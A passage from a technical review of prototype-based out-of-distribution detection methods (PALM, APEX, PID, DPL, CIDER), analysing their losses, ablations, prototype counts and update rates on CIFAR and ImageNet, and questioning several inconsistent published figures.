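The attraction would not weaken much as the prototypes merged. With 100 classes and six prototypes per class, each prototype has five others from its own class and 594 from other classes. Even at the merged simplex, those five supply about 6% of the denominator in the PID version, so the attraction keeps about 94% of its full strength. In the APEX version, the attraction does not weaken at all.

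### What keeps the prototypes apart

Several parts of the method counteract this merging. As in CIDER, a loss between prototypes can move them only by changing the embeddings that contribute to them. Each update weights new embeddings by 0.001, which also makes the gradient at least a thousand times weaker. The attraction between prototypes may therefore have little effect during training.

The prototypes also start at random positions, drawn by default from a uniform distribution. If they are drawn from a normal distribution instead, they are almost at right angles to one another in 128 dimensions, and the updates move them slowly. The results were still similar, with an average FPR95 of 30.69% for the normal distribution and 28.02% for the uniform one.

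Balanced assignment gives every prototype a share of the images, which prevents one from taking over the whole class. However, it gives identical weights to identical prototypes, so it cannot separate two that have already merged. For two prototypes that are very close but not identical, a first-order approximation of the balanced weights (without pruning) gives the difference between the average embeddings that update them:

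$$\bar z_1 - \bar z_2 \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\Sigma_c\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Here $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of the class's embeddings. The prototypes therefore move apart only along directions whose variance exceeds roughly $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a standard deviation of about 13 degrees. A class as tight as CIDER's on CIFAR-10 has a total variance of about 0.13, so a single direction would need to account for more than a third of it. If none did, the two prototypes would move back together under balanced assignment alone. Pruning works against this, because each image stops contributing to its farthest prototype even when all six are almost equally far away.

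Published measurements do not show how far PALM's prototypes for the same class merge in practice. Lu and colleagues do not report the angles between them. In the APEX paper, Peng and colleagues checked a trained PALM model for collisions only between prototypes of different classes. PID, which adds and removes prototypes during training, ended with 168 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, an average of fewer than two per class. This suggests that six per class may be more than most classes need, although PID's removal rules also affect the number.

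### Ablations on the number of prototypes and the assignment

The most direct evidence that the prototypes of each class remain at least partly distinct for much of training comes from varying $K$, the number of prototypes per class. Lu and colleagues found that detection improved as $K$ increased and was worse with only one prototype per class. If the prototypes merged early in training, adding more should make little difference.

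With one prototype per class ($K = 1$), the numerator of the contrastive loss is an empty sum, so its logarithm is undefined. The single-prototype run must have used a different loss or left this term out, and the paper doesn't specify which. Part of the drop in performance may come from that change. Comparisons among larger values of $K$ don't have this problem.

Spreading each image's weight over several prototypes (soft assignment) worked better than assigning it to just one (hard assignment). Lu and colleagues attribute this to fewer poor local optima. With only a few images per class in a batch, hard assignment would move some prototypes using a single image, so soft assignment may help simply by reducing noise.

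The pruning experiment varied how many of its six prototype weights each image keeps. Detection improved substantially as this number rose to five, the default, which removes only one weight. This result mainly supports spreading an image's weight across many prototypes, and gives little support to the idea that distant prototypes interfere with training.

Without the contrastive loss ($\lambda = 0$), the paper reports an average FPR95 of 33.77% and AUROC of 92.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 28.02% and 93.82% at the default of $\lambda = 1$. FPR95 was slightly lower, at 27.65%, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Results vary considerably between training runs, which makes the nearly six-point difference in FPR95 between $\lambda = 0$ and the default harder to interpret.

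Lu and colleagues report that the full method has a mean FPR95 of 31.34% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.88 points. The five dataset averages in the same row have a mean of 29.08%, so at least one of the figures is wrong. With either mean, the result without the contrastive loss is only about one standard deviation worse. Showing that the loss helps would require more runs at $\lambda = 0$.

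### Results with labels

The main experiment used a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in per cent for PALM and two competing methods. One of them, NPOS, generates artificial outliers during training.

| Unknown data | CIDER, KNN | NPOS, KNN | PALM, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 12.55 / 97.83 | 10.62 / 97.49 | 3.29 / 99.23 |
| Textures | 35.55 / 92.26 | 24.92 / 91.35 | 33.56 / 92.49 |
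| LSUN | 30.24 / 92.79 | 20.61 / 92.61 | 9.86 / 98.01 |
| iSUN | 45.97 / 88.94 | 35.94 / 88.94 | 28.71 / 94.64 |
| Places365 | 79.93 / 74.87 | 67.96 / 78.81 | 64.66 / 84.72 |
| Average | 40.85 / 89.34 | 32.01 / 89.84 | 28.02 / 93.82 |

PALM improves on CIDER on all five datasets, and LSUN accounts for only about a third of the gain in average FPR95. On Places365, where CIDER's dispersion loss had made detection worse, PALM's AUROC is almost ten points higher than CIDER's. The choice of score does not explain the overall gain, since PALM with the KNN score still had an average FPR95 of 30.23%.

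PALM's advantage over NPOS in FPR95 is less certain. It is four points in the table but 0.7 to 2.9 points when PALM's result is averaged over three runs, which is within the variation between runs. When the APEX group ran PALM themselves, they obtained an AUROC of 92.47% and an FPR95 of 33.41%, which is worse than NPOS's. Most of the increase in FPR95 was on iSUN and Textures. PALM's AUROC is at least 2.6 points higher than NPOS's in all of these comparisons.

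These gains required little extra computation. An epoch took 19.87 seconds with PALM, 19.23 with SupCon and 23.65 with CIDER. The 600 prototypes add 76,800 numbers to a network with about 21.6 million parameters. The gap between CIDER and SupCon was much larger in Zou and colleagues' experiments, so the gap depends heavily on the implementation and hardware.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PALM's average FPR95 was 14.96%, worse than CIDER's 13.01% and slightly worse than SupCon's with either score. PALM was better than CIDER on SVHN, LSUN and Textures, but it accepted 34.07% of the iSUN images, compared with 20.21% for CIDER, and 28.81% of the Places365 images, compared with 23.88%. PALM had the highest average AUROC in the comparison, 97.57%, but this was only 0.31 points above CIDER's.

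The CIFAR-10 result does not fit well with the argument about varied classes. CIFAR-10 classes such as bird and truck are broader than most CIFAR-100 classes, so several prototypes should help at least as much on CIFAR-10. The smaller room for improvement on CIFAR-10 would explain a small gain better than a loss. PALM's advantage on CIFAR-100 may therefore come partly from other changes, such as slower prototype updates.

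To test PALM on larger photographs, Lu and colleagues followed CIDER's fine-tuning procedure on 100 ImageNet classes, but used a ResNet-50. The table shows average FPR95 and AUROC over the same four unknown datasets.

| Training and score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon, Mahalanobis | 32.35 | 92.60 |
| SupCon, KNN | 37.85 | 92.72 |
| CIDER | 37.47 | 93.12 |
| PALM, Mahalanobis | 33.17 | 94.11 |

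PALM was better than CIDER on both FPR95 and AUROC. SupCon with the Mahalanobis score had a slightly lower FPR95 than PALM but also a lower AUROC. SupCon did better on the scene images, accepting 30.34% of SUN images while PALM accepted 42.37%. PALM was better on Textures and iNaturalist. In this experiment, PALM had no clear advantage in FPR95 over a loss without prototypes.

### Training without labels

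Because the assignment step finds groups automatically, PALM can also train without class labels. It then keeps one set of prototypes for the whole dataset and assigns every image to several of them. The loss for an embedding $z_i$ with weights $w_i$ is

$$\ell(z_i,w_i) = -\log\sum_{k}\frac{w_{i,k}\exp(\mu_k^\top z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\mu_{k'}^\top z_i/\tau)}$$

This loss alone gives the network little reason to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same thing. PALM therefore borrows another idea from SwAV and swaps their weights. If $\tilde z_i$ is the embedding of the other copy and $\tilde w_i$ its weights, the training loss is

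$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsup}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\big[\ell(z_i,\tilde w_i) + \ell(\tilde z_i,w_i)\big]$$

Each copy has to match the prototypes assigned to the other, so the network learns to ignore differences such as cropping.

On unlabelled CIFAR-100, this version reached an average FPR95 of 43.37% and an AUROC of 88.07%. CSI, a contrastive method that combines several transformations of each image, reached 53.55% and 86.11% with about four times as much computation. Roughly two thirds of the gain in FPR95 came from iSUN. On Textures, PALM had a slightly lower FPR95 than CSI but also a lower AUROC (88.33% compared with 92.13%).

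Detection remained poor on Places365, where PALM trained without labels had an FPR95 of 85.63%, compared with 77.51% for the simpler SimCLR. Training with labels reduced PALM's FPR95 on Places365 to 64.66% and lowered its average across the five datasets by 15 points.

Lu and colleagues also compared unlabelled PALM with SwAV and with PCL, which finds its prototypes by periodically clustering all training images. PALM detected unknown images better than both. SwAV uses the same assignment step and swapped loss as PALM, and differs mainly in learning its prototypes by gradient descent. In a separate test, updating the prototypes by moving average instead of gradient descent markedly improved unlabelled PALM.

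## APEX and PID: a different number of prototypes for each class

PALM requires users to set the number of prototypes per class by hand, a limitation that Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Two methods from 2026, APEX and PID, keep PALM's losses and balanced assignment but let the number of prototypes differ between classes. APEX chooses the numbers before training, while PID adds and removes prototypes during training. Both report lower error rates than PALM on CIFAR-100. However, APEX's gain is nearly zero against PALM's original results, and PID's gain depends on one precisely tuned threshold.

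### Colliding prototypes in PALM

APEX is motivated by a defect that its developers found in a PALM model they had trained themselves. They gave each of the model's 600 prototypes a separation score, which is close to zero when a prototype of another class points in almost the same direction. The lowest score was 0.000. They counted any score below 0.01 as a collision and found most collisions between similar classes, such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train.

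APEX describes this result as 55 colliding pairs that involve 9.17% of all prototypes. But 55 is 9.17% of the 600 prototypes, so it is almost certainly the number of colliding prototypes, and a table in the same paper labels it that way. Each colliding prototype has a partner, so there are at least 28 pairs. With six prototypes per class, the 55 prototypes come from at least ten classes.

A collision makes two known classes harder to tell apart, but an OOD detector does not need to distinguish between known classes, such as leopards and tigers. The Mahalanobis score also does not use the prototypes. Collisions could still be a sign of poorly arranged features, but it takes an experiment to show that removing collisions improves OOD detection.

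### Choosing the number of prototypes with BIC

APEX sets the number of prototypes $K$ for each class before training. It passes the class's training images through DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta trained without labels, and fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components to the resulting features. It then picks the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln \hat L$$

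Here $p$ is the number of parameters in the mixture, $n$ the number of images and $\hat L$ the likelihood of the features under the fitted mixture. More components always allow a better fit, so selecting by likelihood alone would favour the largest $K$. The first term counters this by adding $\ln n$ for every extra parameter. Half the BIC is roughly the length of a message that describes the mixture and then the data, which is why APEX presents its method as an application of the minimum description length principle.

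A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so each parameter adds a penalty of $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$. If each image had only one feature, a mixture of $K$ Gaussians would have $K$ means, $K$ variances and $K-1$ free weights. The log-likelihoods in this table are invented.

| Components | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1,060 | 12.4 | 2,132.4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1,000 | 31.1 | 2,031.1 |
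| 3 | 8 | −994 | 49.7 | 2,037.7 |

The second component raises the log-likelihood by 60, far more than the 9.3 needed to offset the BIC penalty for three extra parameters. The third raises it by only 6, so two components give the best BIC.

With real features, the $K$ that BIC selects depends heavily on the form of the Gaussians. The smallest DINOv2 model produces 384 features per image. If every component has its own variance for each feature, an extra component adds 769 parameters and must raise the log-likelihood by about 2,390 to improve the BIC. The required gain is only about 1,200 if all components share a single variance. Choosing $K$ by BIC therefore still requires judgement about the form of the Gaussians.

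DINOv2 also brings in outside data. Meta trained it on 142 million images, while the methods that APEX is compared with on CIFAR-100 learn only from the 50,000 CIFAR training images. The comparison is therefore not strictly fair, although choosing $K$ transfers only one whole number per class from DINOv2. An experiment in the APEX paper indicates how much these numbers matter by comparing the BIC values with random ones and with the same BIC values shuffled among the classes. The table shows FPR95 and AUROC in per cent, averaged over the five usual unknown datasets.

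| Prototypes per class | FPR95 | AUROC | Colliding prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six for every class (PALM) | 33.41 | 92.47 | 55 |
| Random, uniform | 32.74 | 91.79 | 25 |
| Random, Dirichlet noise | 31.89 | 92.04 | 22 |
| BIC values, shuffled | 30.81 | 92.41 | 18 |
| BIC values | 30.10 | 92.60 | 0 |

FPR95 falls with the number of collisions, as the APEX paper predicts. But shuffling the BIC values, which gives most classes the wrong $K$, still improves on PALM by 2.6 points, compared with 3.3 points without shuffling. Matching $K$ to the right class therefore adds only 0.7 points, about half the 1.29-point standard deviation reported for adaptive $K$. The APEX paper calls the correct match the cornerstone of the method's success, but these figures do not support that claim. The figures suggest that DINOv2 gave APEX little advantage, but also that the complexity of each class matters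 little.

The collision count is also sensitive to the threshold. With BIC values, the lowest separation score is 0.013, just above the threshold of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, APEX would have had collisions too.

### A detection score that uses the prototypes

PALM discards its prototypes after training, which APEX argues wastes information. APEX's score divides the Mahalanobis distance to each class by a confidence for that class. This confidence is high when the class's images lie close to its prototypes (cohesion) and those prototypes lie far from the prototypes of other classes (separation).

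If an image is at a distance of 30 from a class with a confidence of 1.2, its adjusted distance is 25. At the same distance from a class with a confidence of 0.8, its adjusted distance would be 37.5. The detector therefore accepts images more readily near well-defined classes than near poorly defined ones. This also penalises genuine images of the poorly defined classes, so the adjustment helps only if unknown images fall near those classes more often than known images do.

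On CIFAR-100, the new score lowered average FPR95 from 30.10% to 29.32% and raised AUROC from 92.60% to 92.91%. FPR95 was 29.62% with separation alone and 29.85% with cohesion alone. The full method's FPR95 is 4.1 points lower than that of the group's own PALM run, with 3.3 points coming from adaptive $K$ and 0.8 from the score. A separate parameter sets how strongly the confidence affects the distance, and results were stable for values between 0.3 and 0.7.

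APEX also applied the score to CIDER, where FPR95 fell by more, from 46.97% to 43.36%. Much of that drop probably comes from replacing KNN with a Mahalanobis distance, which alone lowered FPR95 by 2.5 points in the original CIDER experiments.

### APEX against the published PALM results

APEX's reported gain depends on which PALM results are used as the baseline. The table lists FPR95 in per cent on CIFAR-100. The last two rows give each paper's reported average and the mean of its five values.

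| Unknown data | PALM, APEX group's run | PALM, original paper | APEX, adaptive K only | APEX, full | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 3.27 | 2.08 |
| Textures | 44.06 | 33.56 | 33.67 | 33.31 | 31.26 |
| LSUN | 10.58 | 9.86 | 9.91 | 9.69 | 8.78 |
| iSUN | 41.56 | 28.71 | 28.79 | 28.24 | 18.48 |
| Places365 | 67.80 | 64.66 | 64.72 | 63.97 | 65.75 |
| Reported average | 33.41 | 28.02 | 30.10 | 29.32 | 25.27 |
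| Mean of the five | 33.41 | 28.02 | 28.10 | 27.70 | 25.27 |

The reported averages for the two versions of APEX are 2.0 and 1.6 points higher than the means of their five values. The AUROC averages also don't match the values for the individual datasets, so some of the published figures must be wrong.

The third and fourth columns are nearly identical. APEX with adaptive $K$ differs from the original PALM results by at most 0.12 points on any dataset, although the APEX group reports standard deviations between 1.0 and 4.8 points on these datasets. Independent training runs would hardly ever agree this closely, and the reason is unclear. The figures show no gain from adaptive $K$ over PALM as Lu and colleagues first reported it. Even the full method is only 0.3 points better than that result if we average its five dataset scores ourselves, and it is 1.3 points worse if we use its reported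 average.

The gains were also small elsewhere. On 100 ImageNet classes, APEX reached an average FPR95 of 32.43%, compared with 33.89% for PALM when the APEX group ran it and 33.17% in PALM's original run. SupCon with the Mahalanobis score, which the APEX group left out of this comparison, had already reached 32.35%, though its AUROC was lower. On four near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 66.48% with PALM to 63.33% with APEX. Adaptive $K$ accounted for 2.6 points of this drop.

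### How PID splits and removes prototypes

PID, short for "prototype birth and death", adjusts the number of prototypes while the network trains. Peng and colleagues base these adjustments on the network's own embeddings, so PID needs no outside model.

A prototype splits when its images are too spread out. Let $\bar z_{c,k}$ be the average of the embeddings that belong to prototype $k$ of class $c$, without rescaling. The variance is the mean squared distance to this average. For embeddings of length one, it simplifies to

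$$v_{c,k} = 1 - \lVert \bar z_{c,k} \rVert^2$$

If this variance stays above twice the average over the class's prototypes, PID replaces the prototype with two new ones, placed along the direction in which its images vary most.

This rule compares a prototype only with others of the same class. If a class has six prototypes with equal variance, none of them splits, however varied the class's images are. If five have the same variance, the sixth splits only if its variance is more than 2.5 times theirs. When a class has two prototypes, neither can split, because the threshold of twice their average variance equals the sum of their variances. The number of prototypes therefore depends more on how much variance differs between a class's prototypes than on how varied the class is overall.

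To decide which prototypes to remove, PID computes a boundary score:

$$B_{c,k} = \frac{\min_{c'\ne c,\,k'}\big(1-\mu_{c,k}^\top\mu_{c',k'}\big)}{\min_{k'\ne k}\big(1-\mu_{c,k}^\top\mu_{c,k'}\big)}$$

PID scores each prototype by dividing its cosine distance to the nearest prototype of another class by its distance to the nearest other prototype of its own class. It removes prototypes that score below 2.5. Peng and colleagues say that this removes redundant prototypes and those in regions where the boundary between classes is unclear.

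The formula penalises prototypes that are close to another class, but it does not remove redundant ones. Suppose two prototypes of a class are 5 degrees apart and the nearest other class is 60 degrees away. They are nearly duplicates, but both score about 130, so PID keeps them. A prototype that lies 60 degrees from the nearest one of its own class and 90 degrees from every other class represents a distinct group of images and is far from any boundary, but it scores 2.0, so PID removes it. When other classes are at right angles, the rule removes any prototype more than about 53 degrees from its nearest companion in the same class. This works against PALM's reason for using several prototypes.

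PID changes the prototypes only between epochs 200 and 300 of a 500-epoch training run, once the features have stabilised. It only splits prototypes in the first 50 of these epochs and only removes them in the next 50. After any split or removal, a cooldown rule pauses further changes for five epochs so that the network can adapt. Each phase therefore has time for only about ten rounds of changes.

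The total number of prototypes rose to 726 by epoch 250 and then fell to 168 by epoch 300. PID removed 558 prototypes in about ten rounds, an average of more than 50 per round. If every class kept at least one prototype, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one. The boundary score is undefined for these classes because there is no second prototype to compare with, so PID must handle them with a rule that the paper does not give.

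### PID's results and their sensitivity

On CIFAR-100, PID has an average FPR95 of 25.27%, which is 8.1 points better than the PALM run it is compared with. The APEX paper uses the same PALM run. Almost nine tenths of the gain comes from iSUN and Textures, where that run was much worse than the original PALM results. Compared with the original results, PID is better by 2.8 points in FPR95 and 0.1 in AUROC, and it is slightly worse on Places365.

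Peng and colleagues tested prototype removals and splits separately and together. FPR95 was 43.04% with neither, 41.20% with removals only, 34.42% with splits only and 25.27% with both. The 43.04% is puzzling because PID without splits and removals should be equivalent to PALM with a fixed number of prototypes, yet it did almost ten points worse than the PALM run in the same paper. A different starting number of prototypes could explain some of this gap. The paper does not state PID's starting number, but the splitting rule implies that some classes began with at least three prototypes.

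The next table varies how many times the class average a prototype's variance must exceed before it splits.

| Variance factor | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 34.71 | 33.44 | 36.70 | 25.27 | 38.56 | 42.17 |

PID beats the PALM run's 33.41% only when the factor is 2.0. Peng and colleagues conclude that the factor needs precise tuning, and they list this sensitivity as a limitation. However, the results at 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 are similar, so it is hard to see why changing the factor by 5% should worsen the result by 11 points. Another plausible explanation is that the run at 2.0 was a lucky one. The headline result uses the same setting and the same average, so if they chose the factor from this table, they tuned it on the test data.

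The removal threshold shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. FPR95 ranged from 28.98% to 32.85% at the four other values tested, with no clear trend. The cooldown length also had a large effect, but phases of 30 to 70 epochs gave similar results.

PID's average FPR95 on near-OOD data was 63.59%, compared with 66.48% for PALM. Most of this gain came from a set of resized ImageNet pictures, on which FPR95 fell from 28.68% to 19.28%. With CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, PID had the lowest AUROC of the seven methods compared, at 67.71%. PALM reached 70.21%, CIDER 73.30%, and a detector that uses the classifier's highest softmax probability 76.30%. PALM and PID thus did better on far-OOD data but worse at detecting the unknown images that most resemble the training photographs.

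### Variation between runs

PID's gain in average FPR95 may be less secure than the reported standard deviation of 1.43 points suggests, because the paper does not give the number of runs. The standard deviations for PID and full APEX also differ by at most 0.12 points on every dataset, which is much closer than one would expect for two methods over a small number of runs.

A later experiment suggests that the results of this kind of training can vary far more. Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, kept PALM's loss and training procedure but gave the network a fourth input channel that contains edges and fine texture. As a control, they filled the channel with zeros. The zeros add nothing to the first layer's output, so the network should behave like ordinary PALM apart from its random starting weights. Its FPR95 was 54.02%,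 compared with 33.41% for the PALM run. Unless something else differed between the two runs, the random starting weights can shift FPR95 by more than 20 points.

The real fourth channel lowered FPR95 to 25.73%, almost the same as PID's result, without adapting the number of prototypes. Over three runs, FPR95 averaged 26.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.73 points. Cheng and colleagues list 31.34% for PALM, with a standard deviation of 3.88 points. The original PALM paper gives the same figures, so these are probably not a new measurement.

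APEX, PID and this work share authors, and all three use the same PALM run as a baseline. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have reproduced APEX or PID. Cheng and colleagues published their comparison after both methods but included neither.

### A continuous distribution of prototypes

Another way to avoid choosing $K$ is to replace the separate prototypes with a continuous distribution. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* that no finite number of prototypes can fully capture the variation within a class. Their method, DPL, treats each class as having infinitely many prototypes, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. (This Peng is not the first author of APEX and PID.)

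A loss over infinitely many prototypes sounds impossible to compute, but Gaussians make the necessary averages simple. If a prototype $\mu$ follows a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\mu^\top z/\tau)\big] = \exp\left(\frac{m^\top z}{\tau} + \frac{z^\top\Sigma z}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The first term is the usual similarity to a single prototype. The second is larger when the embedding points in a direction where the prototypes vary widely. At $\tau = 0.1$, a variance of 0.01 in the direction of $z$ has the same effect as raising the cosine by 0.05. DPL uses a closed form of this kind, so it can train without sampling prototypes.

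The APEX and PID papers cite DPL but leave it out of their main CIFAR-100 comparisons. Cheng and colleagues list DPL results on three training datasets. The table shows average FPR95 and AUROC as percentages, with the original PALM results for comparison.

| Training data | PALM | DPL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.96 / 97.57 | 8.61 / 98.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.02 / 93.82 | 32.90 / 91.64 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 33.17 / 94.11 | 26.74 / 95.26 |

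DPL was clearly better than PALM on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet classes, and worse on CIFAR-100. Its ImageNet result is 5.7 points better than APEX's. Most of the ImageNet improvement over PALM comes from iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 32.08% to 10.05%, but FPR95 rose on Places from 41.22% to 48.25%. About two thirds of the CIFAR-10 improvement comes from iSUN.

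## How prototype updates and temperature change the result

The update factor α determines how quickly prototypes follow the embeddings. In CIDER and PALM, it also determines how strongly a loss between prototypes can affect the network, because that loss reaches the network only through the prototype updates. The temperature τ determines which images and pairs of classes a loss weights most heavily. In PALM's experiments, halving or doubling τ raised average FPR95 by more than 20 points, far more than changing the loss weight or the prototypes' starting positions did.

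### How a loss between prototypes trains the network

CIDER's dispersion loss contains only prototypes, which gradient descent does not adjust. The loss can still train the network because CIDER updates the prototypes with the current batch's embeddings before computing it, which makes the loss a function of those embeddings. If the prototypes were constants, the loss would have no gradient with respect to the network.

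Consider one update with an embedding $z$. Let $m = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)z$ be the mixture before rescaling and $\mu' = m/\lVert m\rVert$ the new prototype. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mu'}{\partial z} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lVert m\rVert}\,\big(I - \mu'\mu'^\top\big)$$

The length of $m$ is close to 1 when the embedding lies near its prototype, so the gradient that reaches the embedding is roughly proportional to $1-\alpha$. A single update passes on about 50% of the gradient at $\alpha = 0.5$, 5% at 0.95 and 0.1% at 0.999.

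The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that points along the prototype, since rescaling to length one cancels any change in length. Two prototypes that coincide therefore do not repel each other, because the push between them points along their shared direction. They start to repel each other only once they differ slightly.

Lu and colleagues confirm this gradient path for PALM. CIDER's pseudocode has the same order of steps but does not specify where gradients stop. The loss ablation implies that some gradient flows through the prototypes, because if CIDER had treated them as constants, adding the dispersion loss would have changed the results only by chance. Adding it raised AUROC on LSUN by 10.6 points, almost six times the standard deviation of 1.8 that Ming and colleagues report over three runs.

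### The current batch's share of a prototype

CIDER updates a prototype once for every copy of its class in the batch. Ignoring the rescaling, $n$ updates turn the old prototype $\mu_0$ into

$$\mu_n = \alpha^n\mu_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{\,n-i} z_i$$

In the updated prototype, the old prototype has weight $\alpha^n$ and the batch's $n$ embeddings have a total weight of $1-\alpha^n$. If a training step shifts all $n$ embeddings by the same small amount, the prototype moves by $1-\alpha^n$ times that amount. The batch's weight therefore also measures how strongly the dispersion loss acts on a class as a whole.

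A batch of 512 images gives 1,024 copies, or about 10 per class on CIFAR-100 and 100 on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table shows how many independent embeddings a plain average would need to be as steady as the moving average. In the long run, this number is $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$.

| Training data | α | Copies per class | Batch's share | Equivalent plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.999 | 3 copies |
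| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.40 | 39 copies |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.99 | 39 copies |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.63 | 199 copies |

Ming and colleagues obtained their best CIFAR-100 result at α = 0.5, while their CIFAR-10 results were better with larger values, between 0.95 and 0.99. They do not explain the difference. One hypothesis is that the dispersion loss works well only if the current batch supplies most of each prototype. A CIFAR-100 class has a tenth as many copies in a batch as a CIFAR-10 class, so it needs a much smaller α for the batch to supply a similar share of the prototype.

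In this view, α acts as a hidden weight on the dispersion loss. The dispersion loss repels each copy from other prototypes with weights that add up, on average over the copies of a class, to $2(1-\alpha^n)/(N\tau)$, where $N$ is the number of copies in the batch. For the compactness loss with $\lambda_c = 2$, the corresponding sum is $2(1-p)/(N\tau)$, where $p$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. On CIFAR-100, raising α from 0.5 to 0.95 therefore weakens dispersion relative to compactness by a factor of 2.5, just as raising $\lambda_c$ from 2 to 5 would. That is outside the range of 0.5 to 2 in which detection stayed fairly stable.

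The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Ming and colleagues describe detection on CIFAR-100 as competitive across a wide range of α, so detection can still work well when the batch share is small. On CIFAR-10, α = 0.99 works well even though the batch supplies only 63% of each prototype. Changing α also changes how noisy and up to date the prototypes are, and either could explain the preferred values. A direct test would keep α fixed and multiply the dispersion loss by different constants, or block its gradient.

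The choice of α = 0.5 also relied on the test data, because the curve over α averages FPR95 over the same five unknown datasets as the main results. The best point on the curve, 46.89%, is the main reported result. That result does not seem to come from a lucky run, since three runs averaged 46.45% with a standard deviation of 2.01 points.

### The cost of fast updates

A small α makes a prototype depend heavily on the last few copies of its class. At α = 0.5, the last copy supplies half of the prototype and the last three supply 87.5%. If CIFAR-100 classes were as tight as CIDER's classes on CIFAR-10, such a prototype would typically lie about 13 degrees from the true class direction. At α = 0.95, the error would be about 4 degrees.

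Fast updates can also lower the compactness loss for unusual images without moving the images. Suppose an image lies 60 degrees from its prototype and is the last of its class in the batch. At α = 0.5, the update moves the prototype halfway toward the image, so the loss is computed from an angle of only 30 degrees. With 99 other prototypes at right angles to the image and τ = 0.1, this raises the probability of the correct class from 60% to 98%. At α = 0.95, the prototype would move by less than 3 degrees.

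The other images of the class are then compared with a prototype that one unusual image has moved away from them. CIDER's good result at α = 0.5 suggests that such errors mostly cancel out over many batches, or that the benefit of fast updates outweighs them.

### What α = 0.999 leaves of PALM's contrastive loss

PALM uses the same training data and network as CIDER's main experiment, but its default of α = 0.999 is at the opposite extreme. The two values aren't directly comparable, because CIDER updates a prototype once per copy and PALM once per batch. Over one batch, a CIDER prototype on CIFAR-100 keeps about 0.1% of its old value at α = 0.5 and about 60% at α = 0.95, while a PALM prototype keeps at least 99.8%.

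How fast a PALM prototype moves depends on the scale of the assignment weights. In the published formula, the weights of a class add up to 1, and each of its six prototypes receives a sixth of the total. With batches of 512 images, replacing half of a prototype then takes more than 40 epochs. If the weights of each image add up to 1 instead, it takes about four epochs.

The same factor weakens the prototype contrastive loss. A rough calculation for ten copies per class suggests that, even with the larger assignment weights, this loss has only about 0.7% of the mixture loss's influence on an image that the network assigns to its class with 90% probability. This rises to about 7% at 99% probability, and the two losses have equal influence only at about 99.93%. The weak effect could still add up over some 49,000 batches, especially where the mixture loss doesn't favour one arrangement over another,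 but it is unlikely to shape early training.

The ablation on the weight of the contrastive loss is consistent with a very small effect. A weight of 0.1 gave an FPR95 of 33.04%, close to the result without the loss. The results at the four weights tested, from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. This is less than Lu and colleagues report for repeated runs at the default weight, so variation between runs could explain the differences. However, the two larger weights gave the two best results, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit.

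In PALM, an image may switch between prototypes from batch to batch if the prototypes move quickly. This reason to update prototypes slowly doesn't apply to CIDER, where an image always belongs to the one prototype of its class. Lu and colleagues found that a larger α improved detection in PALM, which they attribute to more consistent assignments, but they describe the influence of α as small and say that any sufficiently large value works well.

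If slow updates mainly keep assignments consistent, a version of PALM with one prototype per class should not need them. Training that version at several values of α would test this explanation. It would also show how much of PALM's advantage over CIDER on CIFAR-100 comes from the number of prototypes and how much from how fast they are updated.

### Moving averages and learned prototypes

Gradient descent can also adjust the prototypes directly, as it adjusts the network's weights. The dispersion loss can then push two prototypes apart without moving any image embeddings. The embeddings follow only because the compactness loss pulls them toward the prototypes' new positions.

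Ming and colleagues compared moving-average updates with learned prototypes on CIFAR-10, with three runs each. With moving averages, average FPR95 was 12.57%, 5.08 points lower than with learned prototypes, and it varied less between runs. AUROC was 97.56% (standard deviation 0.33 points) with moving averages and 96.84% (0.40 points) with learned prototypes. On Textures, AUROC was practically the same, at 97.39% and 97.38%.

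Each version was run only three times, so the AUROC difference is only suggestive. The comparison may also favour moving averages, because both versions used the same learning rate and other settings, and learned prototypes may need a different learning rate from the network. A fairer test would tune that rate separately. Ming and colleagues say learned prototypes can be more sensitive to their starting positions, which better initialisation might partly solve.

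PALM also detected unknown images better with moving averages than with learned prototypes, which Lu and colleagues again attribute to more consistent assignments. DHE's fixed prototypes did slightly better than CIDER's on CIFAR-10, so a prototype does not have to be an average of embeddings to work well.

### Batch size and learning rate

The batch size changes $n$ and therefore the batch's share of each prototype. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.95, halving the batch from 512 to 256 images would reduce this share from 0.40 to 0.23 and weaken the dispersion loss accordingly. At α = 0.5, the share would fall only from 0.999 to 0.97. Squaring α when halving the batch size keeps $\alpha^n$ the same, so 0.95 at 512 images corresponds to about 0.90 at 256.

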